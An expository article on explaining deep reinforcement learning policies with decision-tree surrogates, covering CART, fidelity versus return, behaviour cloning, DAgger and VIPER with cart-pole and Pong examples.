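# Decision trees and mimic models as explanations of deep reinforcement learning policies

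## Policies, demonstrations and surrogate models

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The trained network is a policy, a rule that maps the state an agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. People cannot read the reasons for its actions from its thousands or millions of numerical weights. One common response is to run the network, record what it does, and fit a simpler model to the recording. People then read this simpler model, called a surrogate or mimic model, instead of the network it copies, called the teacher. Decision trees are the usual choice of surrogate. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 34 papers that fit a surrogate to a policy, and half of them use a tree.

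A standard test problem is cart-pole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a small network on a version in which the cart also has to travel to the right. The network earned the maximum reward of 200, averaged over 100 runs. They then extracted a decision tree with three nodes (one yes-or-no test and two leaves), which also earned 200.

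A single test on the state is therefore enough to balance the pole, but the network's choices may not depend on that test. Two controllers can both keep a pole up while pushing in opposite directions in a fair share of the states they pass through, because many wrong pushes are easy to correct one step later. The tree proves that a very simple policy exists for the task. What we can learn from it about the network depends on how often the two agree, in which states, and whether they agree for the same reasons.

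### States, actions and values

Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of a widely used simulator, gives the standard version of the problem. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent can push the cart left or right, and it receives a reward of 1 for every time step. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart runs off its track, or 500 steps have passed (200 in the older version). The return is the total reward a policy collects in an episode, so here it is the number of steps the episode lasts.

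Two functions measure how good a situation is under a given policy π. Write R(s) for the reward in state s and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For an episode of T steps, with V equal to zero once the episode is over:

Vₜ(s) = R(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · Vₜ₊₁(s′)

Qₜ(s, a) = R(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′)

Both sums run over all possible next states s′. The value function V gives the expected reward from step t onward if the agent follows the policy. The Q-function gives the same quantity for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards, so V minus Q is the expected reward lost by taking a once instead of following the policy. For a policy that never drops the pole, V is 200 at the start of a 200-step episode. If the pole is upright and still, either push has a Q-value of about 200. If the pole is leaning hard, and a push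 the wrong way brings it down five steps later whatever the agent does next, that push has a Q-value of about 5. Many algorithms also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more.

A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest value. After each step, the training algorithm compares the network's estimate Q(s, a) with r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted highest Q-value in the next state. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and A2C, instead train a network that outputs action probabilities. They raise the probability of actions that led to more return than expected and lower the probability of the others. The cart-pole network in the opening example was trained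 with a policy-gradient method.

### Three meanings of "demonstration"

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions. What a tree can explain depends on who made the recording and which model was then fitted to it.

In most surrogate work, researchers let the trained network, called the teacher, act. They store each state with the action the network chose and fit the tree to those pairs. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for policies with continuous actions such as steering angles, starts by sampling trajectories in this way. It then repeats the collecting and fitting in a loop known as DAgger, which also records the action the teacher would choose in states that the surrogate reaches when it acts. No human demonstrates the task, and the tree describes only the network.

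The teacher can itself be trained on human demonstrations. In *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots*, Guevarra, Das and colleagues describe an agent that learns manoeuvres from qualified flight instructors by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of actions from a fixed set of recorded states. A tree meant to explain that agent could be fitted to either the instructors' demonstrations or the agent's own. If fitted to the agent's, it would reflect the instructors' habits only as far as the agent had learned them.

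Researchers can also fit a tree directly to a record of human behaviour, without a network. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, logged what people did in a flight simulator, ran a tree-learning program on the log, and used the resulting tree as an autopilot. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, call such programs clones. They regard them as a way of writing down skills that experts have but can't put into words, and report that the approach had its first successes on pole-balancing. These trees look like surrogates, but they copy a person, so there is no trained policy that they could describe correctly or incorrectly.

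### Reading and growing a decision tree

To read a decision tree, a person starts at the top node and follows the branch that matches the answer to each test until they reach a leaf, which gives the action. Each path from top to leaf is a rule that applies only when all its conditions hold. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains a cart-pole tree whose rules a person can check against common sense. Its first tests divide the track into three zones at positions −0.897 and 0.912. In the left-hand zone, the tree pushes the cart right, back toward the middle, unless the cart is moving left and the pole is tilted far to the left and still falling that way, in which case it pushes left to catch the pole. The rules for the right-hand zone mirror these. In the middle zone, the action depends on the pole's angle, its angular velocity and the cart's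 velocity.

The standard way to grow a tree is CART ("classification and regression trees"), which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. According to *Decision Trees* in the scikit-learn manual, the algorithm tries splitting all the data in a node on each feature at each threshold. For each candidate split, it measures how mixed the labels are on the two sides, often using the Gini impurity, Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ), where pₖ is the share of examples with label k. The impurity is zero when all the labels agree. The algorithm weights each side's impurity by that side's share of the examples, adds the two, and keeps the split with the lowest total. It then repeats the process on each side until it reaches a depth limit or too few examples remain.

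Here is one split in full, with made-up numbers. Suppose a teacher pushes right whenever 5 × angle + angular velocity is positive, and left otherwise. (The form is realistic. *CDT* (2020), a paper on cascading decision trees, obtained a cart-pole policy of the same shape by training on reward.) Ten recorded states might look like this, leaving out the cart's position and velocity to keep the sums short:

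| State | Pole angle (rad) | Angular velocity (rad/s) | Teacher's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.30 | left |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.40 | right |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.20 | left |
| 4 | −0.02 | −0.50 | left |
| 5 | −0.01 | 0.10 | right |
| 6 | 0.01 | −0.35 | left |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.25 | right |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.15 | right |
| 9 | 0.06 | −0.25 | right |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | right |

There are four lefts and six rights, so the impurity before any split is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

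States 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9 pass the test "angular velocity ≤ −0.05". The action is left in four of them and right in one, so their impurity is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The action is right in all five other states, so their impurity is 0. The weighted total is 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.16.

The best test on the angle is "angle ≤ 0.015". It puts states 1 to 6 (four lefts and two rights, impurity 0.444) on one side and the other four states (all rights, impurity 0) on the other. The weighted impurity is 0.6 × 0.444 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.267. No other threshold on either feature gives a weighted impurity lower than the 0.16 from the angular velocity split, so CART chooses the angular velocity.

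The result is a three-node tree that matches the teacher on nine of the ten states, missing only state 9. Adding the test "angle ≤ 0.035" on the impure side separates state 9 from the others and gives a five-node tree that is right on all ten. Yet this tree is not a correct account of the teacher's rule. At an angle of −0.10 and an angular velocity of 0.10, the teacher's score is −0.40 and it pushes left, while the tree pushes right. A reader who saw only the tree would also think the teacher checks angular velocity and angle separately, when it adds them together.

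CART is also greedy. It takes the best split at each node without looking ahead, so it can miss the best tree overall. According to scikit-learn's manual, small variations in the data can also produce a completely different tree. This instability is a nuisance in ordinary prediction, but a bigger problem for someone who wants to treat the feature in the top test as the one the teacher depends on most.

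### Hard and soft labels

The table records only the teacher's chosen action, which is a hard label. Under the invented rule, state 9 scores 0.05 and state 10 scores 0.90. The choice is nearly a toss-up in state 9 and clear in state 10, but the table records both as "right". A soft label keeps the difference by storing the network's action probabilities or its Q-values. A tree trained on soft labels predicts these numbers. In the simplest case, CART chooses splits that reduce the squared error, and each leaf holds the average label of its training examples.

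In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) fitted trees to a DQN's Q-values. They cite earlier work on classifiers, where mimic models trained on a network's soft outputs did substantially better than the same models trained on the dataset's hard targets. But using soft labels requires access to the network's outputs as well as its behaviour, and the tree uses nodes to fit the values accurately even where the choice of action is obvious.

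### Fidelity and return

A surrogate is a post-hoc explanation, made after training without changing the model it explains. The alternative is a policy that is readable by design, like the 2024 cart-pole tree above, which was trained directly on reward. Because that tree is the policy, it can be misunderstood but can't be an inaccurate description of the policy, whereas a surrogate can be both.

Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that most methods in the field mimicked and simplified a complex model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) classed tree surrogates as post-hoc approximations and called for interpretable policies, but acknowledged that no general, well-performing method for deep reinforcement learning was known. The balance has since shifted, at least by count. Saulières's survey of papers up to 2024 lists 54 works on policies that are understandable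 by design and 34 on surrogates. However, 20 of the 54 concern hierarchical policies, and several of those were aimed at performance.

The same extracted tree can either replace the network or explain it. Bastani and colleagues wanted the tree to control the system because they could prove things about it that they could not prove about a network. The relevant measure for a replacement is return, the total reward the tree earns when run in the environment. The basic measure for an explanation is fidelity, the measured agreement between surrogate and teacher on a stated set of states. With hard labels, fidelity is the share of states on which the two choose the same action, and with soft labels it is usually an average error.

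A tree can match its teacher network's return without faithfully reproducing the network's behavior. On a simplified Pong game, a 31-node tree and its teacher both earned the perfect score of 250, but a formal check of the tree revealed a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The network did not have this fault, so anyone reading the tree as an account of the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to it. Conversely, Liu and colleagues note that perfect fidelity guarantees equal return but approximate fidelity does not, since the few disagreements may fall on the states that matter most.

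The states on which fidelity is measured matter as much as the percentage. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) scored trees against a cart-pole DQN on a regular grid, with ten steps per state variable and both velocities held between −0.05 and 0.05. In the standard simulator, a single push changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2, so a running policy spends most of its time outside that grid. *ReShap* (2026), which prints trees for agents that play Atari games, illustrates a different problem. One tree, for MsPacman, is a single leaf because the network chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. The tree has perfect fidelity on that recording, and the repeated action reflects poorly on the agent, but the tree doesn't show what the network would do in a state that called for another action.

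A surrogate is faithful if it correctly describes both what the teacher does and what the teacher's choices depend on. Fidelity is evidence that the surrogate correctly describes what the teacher does, but researchers disagree about how much it shows about what those choices depend on.

### From classifiers to control

The idea predates deep learning. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced Trepan, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by using a trained classifier as an oracle. An ordinary tree learner has fewer examples for each successive split along a path. Trepan generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path so far and has the network label them, so that each split is based on at least 1,000 examples. Craven and Shavlik distinguished fidelity (agreement with the network) from accuracy (agreement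 with the truth). On four datasets, trees with at most 15 internal nodes had fidelity between 85.7% and 95.9%. On the heart-disease data, the extracted tree was 81.8% accurate, against 71.0% for a tree that a conventional algorithm learned directly from the data, so learning from the network seems to have worked better than learning from the raw examples.

Craven (1996) applied Trepan to reinforcement learning in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. The teacher was a Q-learning network that controlled the lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, deciding whether each car should stop or continue. Craven recorded 16,623 state-action pairs over 30 simulated hours and extracted a tree with four internal nodes. The tree agreed with the network in about 90% of states, including under traffic patterns absent from the recording. In most of the remaining 10%, the network's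 Q-values for stopping and continuing were almost equal. The result is therefore much better than the 90% figure suggests, which could be seen only from the Q-values. Craven suggested adding a third label, "either", for such states.

In 2006 Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced model compression, which uses a large, accurate model to train a small one. They wanted smaller models more than readable ones. Later work on deep networks, often called distillation, suggested that small models fail mainly because they are hard to train, and that a good teacher model makes training easier.

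Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, returned to explanation. One of their teachers was a cart-pole controller computed by a planning algorithm on a discretised state space, not a neural network. The extracted tree showed that the controller's action depended on the cart's position on its track, which physically should make no difference. The likely cause was that every training run started from a similar place, so position and velocity were correlated and the controller could use either. They checked this finding against the controller itself, and it held. The controller might therefore fail from a different starting point. A specific suspicion like this, which has practical consequences and can be tested on the teacher, is about the best a surrogate can offer.

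In 2018 two methods applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning. VIPER, by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, weights each state by how much a mistake there would reduce future reward, while the linear model U-trees of Liu and colleagues copy Q-values. Liu's group believed theirs was the first work to extend interpretable mimic learning to reinforcement learning, but Craven's work on a lift controller came 22 years earlier. The 2018 methods were new in using deep networks as teachers. These networks behaved in far more complicated ways, so the trees that copied them were larger. VIPER's trees had three nodes for cart-pole, 769 for Atari Pong and 9,757 for a simulated running robot. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) find that extracted trees are still often too large for people to understand reliably.

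## Which states the tree is trained on

A tree learner needs a table of states and actions, and someone has to choose the states. In ordinary classification, a representative sample is enough, because misclassifying one patient's heart-disease record doesn't affect the next patient's record. A controller's action, however, helps determine the next state. If a tree pushes the cart the wrong way, the pole tilts a little further, and a few such pushes can lead to states that the teacher never visited and the table doesn't cover.

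### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

The simplest procedure is behaviour cloning. The researcher records the teacher's states and actions over a number of episodes, grows a CART tree on the pairs, treating them as unrelated examples, and checks how often the tree and teacher agree on held-out pairs. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses this method for a team of communicating agents. Each agent's tree comes from 100,000 pairs recorded over 1,000 episodes, and the fidelity score comes from 20,000 held-out pairs. Neither the fit nor the score depends on which states the tree would reach if it chose the actions.

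Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much this can matter. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the tree disagrees with the teacher on a share ε of the states the teacher visits. Until the first disagreement, tree and teacher follow the same path. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the error rate on the teacher's states at that step. After that, the tree may be in states unlike any in the table, where ε puts no limit on its errors. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step:

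extra cost ≤ Σ εₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ εₜ = T²ε

One factor of T counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil.

With an error rate of 1% and an episode of 100 steps, the tree would make one mistake per episode on average if mistakes had no after-effects. The bound gives 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the whole episode, so it rules nothing out. The tree gets through all 100 steps without a mistake with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the first mistake spoils that step and every later one, the expected number of spoiled steps can be calculated exactly as the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ for t from 1 to 100, which is about 37.

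In a milder case, which Ross and colleagues take from earlier work on sequence prediction, a second mistake can cancel the first, and their formula gives about 29 wrong steps. The loss grows with the square of T most clearly in short episodes. When a mistake is permanent, going from 10 to 20 steps raises the expected loss from 0.53 to 1.97 steps, nearly four times as much. In long episodes the growth slows, because the loss can't exceed the number of steps in the episode.

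Many mistakes are easy to undo, and a different bound takes this into account. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. Ross and colleagues compare the tree with the teacher by swapping one for the other step by step. Each swap changes the cost only where the two disagree, and then by at most u, so the total extra cost is at most uTε. In the example, if the teacher could repair any mistake at a cost of three steps, the bound would be 3.

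However, ε is now the error rate on the states the tree visits, which behaviour cloning neither measures nor controls. The bound also uses the worst state the tree reaches. In cart-pole, a single state with the pole leaning hard is enough to make u nearly as large as the episode length.

Actual losses can be far below the worst case. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) extracted ordered lists of if-then rules, which are close relatives of trees, from networks that had learned to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The task's grid has only 16,944 reachable states, few enough to label them all and compute returns exactly. When the networks were fully trained, the rule lists disagreed with them on about 5% of the states the networks visited, counting early steps more heavily. A quadratic worst-case bound allowed a loss of about 990, although the best possible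 return is 0.81. The rule lists' returns were 0.07 higher than the networks', because their choices were at least as good wherever the two disagreed.

Cloning can also work well when the recording is varied. *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020) fitted trees to two hand-written driving policies, using 125,000 examples from simulated traffic on five tracks. Even the smallest trees matched more than 90% of the actions in held-out data. When used to drive, all but the most heavily pruned trees averaged no more than four collisions or standstills in 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Trees trained only on the smallest track did poorly on the others, probably because its traffic was too uniform.

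### DAgger

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects the missing states by letting the student make its mistakes during training:

1. The teacher acts for some episodes, and the learner fits a first tree to the recorded pairs, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The tree acts, and the researcher records the states it reaches.
3. The teacher labels each of these states with the action it would have chosen there. The tree's own actions don't enter the table.
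4. The learner adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new tree to the whole table.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for N rounds, and the researcher keeps the tree that does best in validation.

If the first cart-pole tree lets the cart drift to the end of its track, the second table contains states near that end, each with the push the teacher would make. The teacher can also choose some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor first tree doesn't fill the table with irrelevant states.

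Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, though with linear controllers instead of trees. In a kart race, a human supplied the steering labels. Under a cloned controller, the kart kept falling off the track no matter how many laps of human driving the controller learned from, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings had no examples of Mario standing right against one. The cloned controller often got stuck there.

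DAgger's guarantee compares the student with the best policy of its kind. Let ε_N be the average error of the single best policy in the student's class, chosen with hindsight, on the states from all N rounds. With a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the students satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε_N + O(1)

where J is the total expected cost and O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with T. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a teacher whose share of the acting shrinks quickly. With only a few episodes per round, the required number of rounds grows with u²T² instead. The loss must be bounded, must be at least as large as the disagreement rate, and must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards like a bowl as the policy's parameters change. Strong convexity ensures that refitting on all past data has "no regret": over many rounds, the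 average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy. Any other learner with this property would also do.

A greedily grown tree doesn't meet these conditions. Its error changes in jumps as a threshold moves past a data point, so the error is not convex. The argument also requires the learner to find the best policy for the pooled table in every round, and greedy CART can miss it. CART trees are also unstable, so a new round of states can produce a very different tree with new mistakes. The last tree may be worse than an earlier one, so it is important to keep the best tree from all the rounds.

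A small tree may also be too simple to match the teacher, even if the learner finds the best tree of that size. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) separates error caused by imperfect search from error that remains because no policy in the student's class matches the teacher. Better search can reduce only the search error. In DAgger's bound, the mismatch makes ε_N large, so the bound would guarantee little for a very small tree even if every other assumption held. The case for using DAgger with trees therefore rests mainly on experiments.

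Newer theory has also weakened the general case against cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, −log p, where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's action. For a deterministic teacher that uses the same rule at every step, they proved that the student's shortfall in reward relative to the teacher grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T, and that querying the teacher online can't improve on this without further assumptions. However, the proof requires that the student be able to represent the teacher's policy exactly, which a tree with a dozen leaves can rarely do when the teacher is a network.

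*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that without that condition, any method that adds up a loss over single steps can fall short of the best student in its class by a factor that grows at least in proportion to episode length. This includes the losses that online methods use, so the result applies to DAgger too. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more promising method for weak students. It queries the teacher along the student's path, but the student needs to be able to represent only the teacher's value function, not its policy. The method beat both cloning and DAgger, with the largest gains when the student was much smaller than the teacher. The students were neural networks, so the result is only suggestive for trees.

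### Three ways to sample, compared

*Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) compared three sources of training states on seven control problems. The first was the teacher's own episodes. The second was random points from a box around the states the teacher had visited, which the teacher then labelled. The third was a loop much like DAgger, which started with 20,000 states from the teacher and added 1,000 from the best tree so far in each of ten rounds. Every method used 30,000 states in total.

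The experiments used ordinary CART trees and oblique trees, in which each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The invented cart-pole rule "5 × angle + angular velocity is positive" is an oblique test. The table gives the smallest depth, from 1 to 10, at which the trees solved each problem by reaching a set average return.

| Problem | CART, teacher's episodes | CART, loop | Oblique, teacher's episodes | Oblique, random box | Oblique, loop |
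|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 | 1 | >10 | 1 |
| CartPole | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole swing-up | >10 | >10 | >10 | >10 | 7 |
| LunarLander | >10 | >10 | >10 | 2 | 2 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 |
| Pendulum | >10 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Sum, counting >10 as 10 | 38 | 35 | 37 | 35 | 18 |

With oblique trees, the loop halved the total depth and was the only method that solved every problem. With ordinary CART trees, it helped only on Pendulum. Better training data can't make up for a tree whose tests are too simple, and most published surrogates use ordinary trees.

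Training on the teacher's episodes failed for two reasons. A good pendulum controller swings the pole up quickly and then holds it there, so most of the recorded states are nearly identical. The recording also leaves out states that the teacher has learned to avoid but an imperfect tree ends up in. Random sampling fills these gaps, but it can produce states that are physically impossible, or states where the teacher chooses poorly because its episodes never go there. On MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, Engelhardt and colleagues traced the poor results of shallow random-box trees to the teacher's poor choices in such unvisited states.

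The loop's advantage may be partly due to selection. For each depth, the researchers grew ten oblique trees and kept the one with the highest return. The loop repeated this in each of 11 rounds and kept the best tree overall, so its final tree was the best of 110, compared with the best of ten for the other methods. The loop was also slower, taking about 2,040 seconds per run on CartPole, compared with 187 seconds for training on the teacher's episodes.

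In more recent comparisons, surrogates also acted better when trained on student states. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted about 40,000 small policies to trained networks. Cloning did clearly worse than DAgger on both classic control problems and simulated robots. But their averages pool trees with linear policies and small neural networks, so they don't show how much trees alone gained.

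Garrido-Merchán shows that DAgger's advantage over cloning depends on the task. Each rule list divided every feature into 2 to 12 bins. On LunarLander, where the teacher's return was 221, cloned lists crashed with every number of bins and scored between −467 and −240, even though finer bins raised their agreement with the teacher on the states it visited. DAgger lists improved from −201 with 2 bins to +155 with 12. DAgger also clearly improved scores on CartPole, but by less. On Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing its tip upwards, the two methods scored almost the same.

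### Acting and describing

These comparisons judge surrogates mainly by return, which suits a surrogate meant to replace the network better than one meant to explain it. The states relevant to explaining what the network does in normal operation are those it visits, in the proportions in which it visits them. States that only a tree reaches are a distraction for this purpose, even though the network labelled them correctly.

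The distraction matters because a small tree has room for only a few tests. Suppose a tree can add one more test, and half of its training table comes from the teacher's episodes and half from the tree's. Test A would correct 2% of the teacher's states and none of the tree's. Test B would correct 0.2% of the teacher's states and 6% of the tree's. B corrects 3.1% of the pooled table and A only 1%, so a learner that minimises errors picks B. B suits a tree that has to recover from its own mistakes, but A would describe the teacher's usual behaviour better. DAgger can make the table much more unbalanced. If it runs ten rounds of equal size and the teacher plays only the first, nine-tenths of the table comes from trees.

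Surrogates built to explain an agent often use DAgger. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) pools the states the agent visits with those the tree visits to prevent errors from accumulating, although the tree is meant to give a readable account of the agent's behaviour. Pooling is reasonable if readers also want to know what the agent would do after being knocked off course, but it would be better to choose states by the disturbances the agent is likely to meet, such as a gust of wind or an unusual starting position, because the states in a DAgger table depend on the mistakes that a particular series of trees happened to make.

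The choice of training states makes little difference when tree and teacher visit the same states. By the argument behind the T²ε bound, their paths separate in at most a fraction Tε of episodes. With 100 steps and a disagreement in one of every 10,000 states, that is at most 1%. With a disagreement in one of every ten, the paths could separate in almost every episode, and the effect depends on the task. In Acrobot, they tend to come back together, while a lander that has started to tumble may never return to a state the teacher normally visits. Narrow starting conditions and a teacher that rarely varies its behaviour make the choice matter more, because the recording then contains few examples of recovery.

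When the sets do differ, one fidelity figure can't cover both uses. Garrido-Merchán's best LunarLander lists, trained with DAgger, recovered much of the teacher's return but agreed with the teacher on only about 78% of the states the teacher visited in its own flights. As a description of the teacher network, such a list would be wrong about roughly one decision in five.

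## Weighting mistakes by their cost

DAgger changes which states go into the training table, but the tree learner still counts every disagreement with the teacher as one error. In cart-pole, a wrong push counts the same whether the pole is upright and still or about to fall, although only the second mistake ends the episode. VIPER, developed by Bastani and colleagues, uses the teacher's Q-function to distinguish these mistakes, so that a small tree can use its few tests on the states where the choice of action matters.

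### The price of a wrong action

VIPER starts from a loss that measures a mistake in lost reward. For a student policy π in state s at step t, the loss is

ℓₜ(s, π) = Vₜ(s) − Qₜ(s, π(s))

where V and Q are the teacher's value function and Q-function. The loss is zero if the student takes the teacher's action. In the earlier cart-pole example, a wrong push costs about 0 with the pole upright and about 195 with the pole leaning hard.

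Added up along the student's own path, these losses equal the student's shortfall exactly:

J(student) − J(teacher) = expected sum of ℓₜ(sₜ, student) over all T steps

where J is again the total expected cost, which here is minus the return. To see why, take the reward the student has collected so far and add what the teacher would collect if it took over now. At the start of the episode this total is the teacher's expected return, and at the end it is the student's return. Each action by the student lowers the expected total by exactly ℓₜ, so the losses must add up to the difference.

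### A chain where agreement misleads

Bastani and colleagues use a small artificial problem to show how poorly the number of disagreements can reflect the reward they lose. With the size parameter k set to 9, the problem has a row of 19 states, numbered −9 to 9, and an episode lasts 30 steps. The agent starts at state 0 and can move left or right. At state −8 it can also move down, to a prize worth 30. State 9, at the right-hand end, is worth 30 − α, or 29.5 if α = 0.5. All other states are worth nothing, and the episode is effectively over once the agent reaches the prize or leaves either end of the row.

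The teacher walks left to state −8, moves down and collects 30. Compare two very simple students:

| Student | States passed through | Disagreements with the teacher | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 to −9 | 1 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 to 9 | 9 of 10 | 29.5 |

The student that always goes left copies the teacher perfectly until state −8, where it walks past the prize. A learner that minimises disagreements would choose this student. On a longer chain, the student would disagree with the teacher at an even lower rate and still earn nothing.

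The loss ranks the students correctly. Going right from state 0 has a loss of zero, because the teacher could turn round at state 1 and still reach the prize in time. The same is true of each step up to state 8. Only the step from state 8 to state 9 gives up the prize, and its loss is 0.5 because state 9 is worth almost as much as the prize. The student that always goes left makes one mistake, which has a loss of 30.

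### From the loss to VIPER

CART can't easily use this loss, because the cost of an example depends on which wrong action the tree ends up choosing. Bastani and colleagues therefore give each state a fixed weight, based on the worst action available to the student:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), taking the minimum over all actions a

A state with a large weight is a critical state. VIPER adds one step to the DAgger loop. Before growing each tree, it draws a new table from the pool of labelled states, picking each state with probability proportional to its weight. CART then learns from this table instead of the whole pool.

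The redrawn table can differ greatly from the pool. Suppose a pool of 1,000 cart-pole states contains 990 with weight 1 and 10 with weight 195. The ten critical states then make up 1,950/2,940 of the new table on average, or about 66%. A tree that gets only those ten wrong has an error rate of 1% on the pool but about 66% on the new table, so CART will use its first tests to get them right.

This weighting suits a tree that has to control the system, but it limits what the tree can explain. A state where all actions are equally good has zero weight, so it never enters the table, however often the teacher visits it. The tree still gives an action for that state, but the leaf the state falls into was fitted to other states, so the action isn't evidence of what the network does there.

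The weight is also a cruder measure than the loss. In the chain problem, any unavailable move ends the episode with nothing, so trying to move down from state 0 loses 30. Every state from −8 to 8 therefore has a weight of 30. The weighted total is 30 for always going left and 270 for always going right, which is the wrong order again. The paper's theorem about the chain still holds because it concerns the exact loss. The weights give the right order only if the minimum leaves out unavailable moves. Cart-pole avoids the problem because it has just two actions, so the worst action is the only wrong one.

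### The bound compared with DAgger's

For a version of the method called Q-DAgger, which uses the weights but assumes a learner with a convex loss, Bastani and colleagues prove that at least one of the students satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε_N + Õ(1)

with high probability, where Õ(1) hides constants and logarithmic factors. DAgger's bound has uTε_N in place of Tε_N, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost. But ε_N also means something different in the two bounds. In DAgger's it is based on the rate of disagreement, while in Q-DAgger's it weights each disagreement by its possible cost.

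If u is 195 in 200-step cart-pole episodes and the best available tree disagrees with the teacher in 1% of states, DAgger's bound allows a loss of 195 × 200 × 0.01 = 390, ignoring smaller terms. That is more than the whole return. Q-DAgger's bound allows a loss of only 2 if the disagreements all fall on states with weight 1, but it allows the same 390 if they all fall on states with weight 195. Q-DAgger's bound is therefore an improvement only if the student can match the teacher in the critical states.

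Like DAgger's bound, this one doesn't cover CART trees, and Bastani and colleagues call their use of CART a heuristic. A conference reviewer asked them to discuss how this affects the theoretical result. The bound also requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of the product of episode length and the largest weight. For cart-pole that is over a billion rounds, before constants, whereas the Pong experiment used 80. The evidence for VIPER therefore has to come from experiments.

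### How much smaller the trees get

The main experiment used Atari Pong, which is played to 21 points. The teacher was a deep Q-network that played from the screen image and won every game 21–0. The trees received seven numbers extracted from the image, such as the ball's position and velocity. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees of different depths with VIPER and with plain DAgger, then compared the smallest tree from each method that reached a given score, defined as the tree's points minus its opponent's.

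| Score reached | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's tree was about a tenth the size of DAgger's at the perfect score of 21, and the difference was even larger at a score of 20. Going from 20 to 21 takes six times as many nodes. Even the 127-node tree is hard for a person to take in at once.

On cart-pole, VIPER needed only the three-node tree described at the start. Fitted Q-iteration, an older method that trains a tree policy without a teacher network, reached a return of only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 episodes. On half-cheetah, the simulated running robot, the 9,757-node tree predicts continuous joint forces. Its return was 4,014, about 96% of the network's 4,189. A tree of that size can replace a network, but it is too large for anyone to read as an explanation.

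Bastani and colleagues think the Pong trees are smaller because VIPER concentrates on critical states, but they didn't test this separately. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that smaller trees can perform as well as VIPER's.

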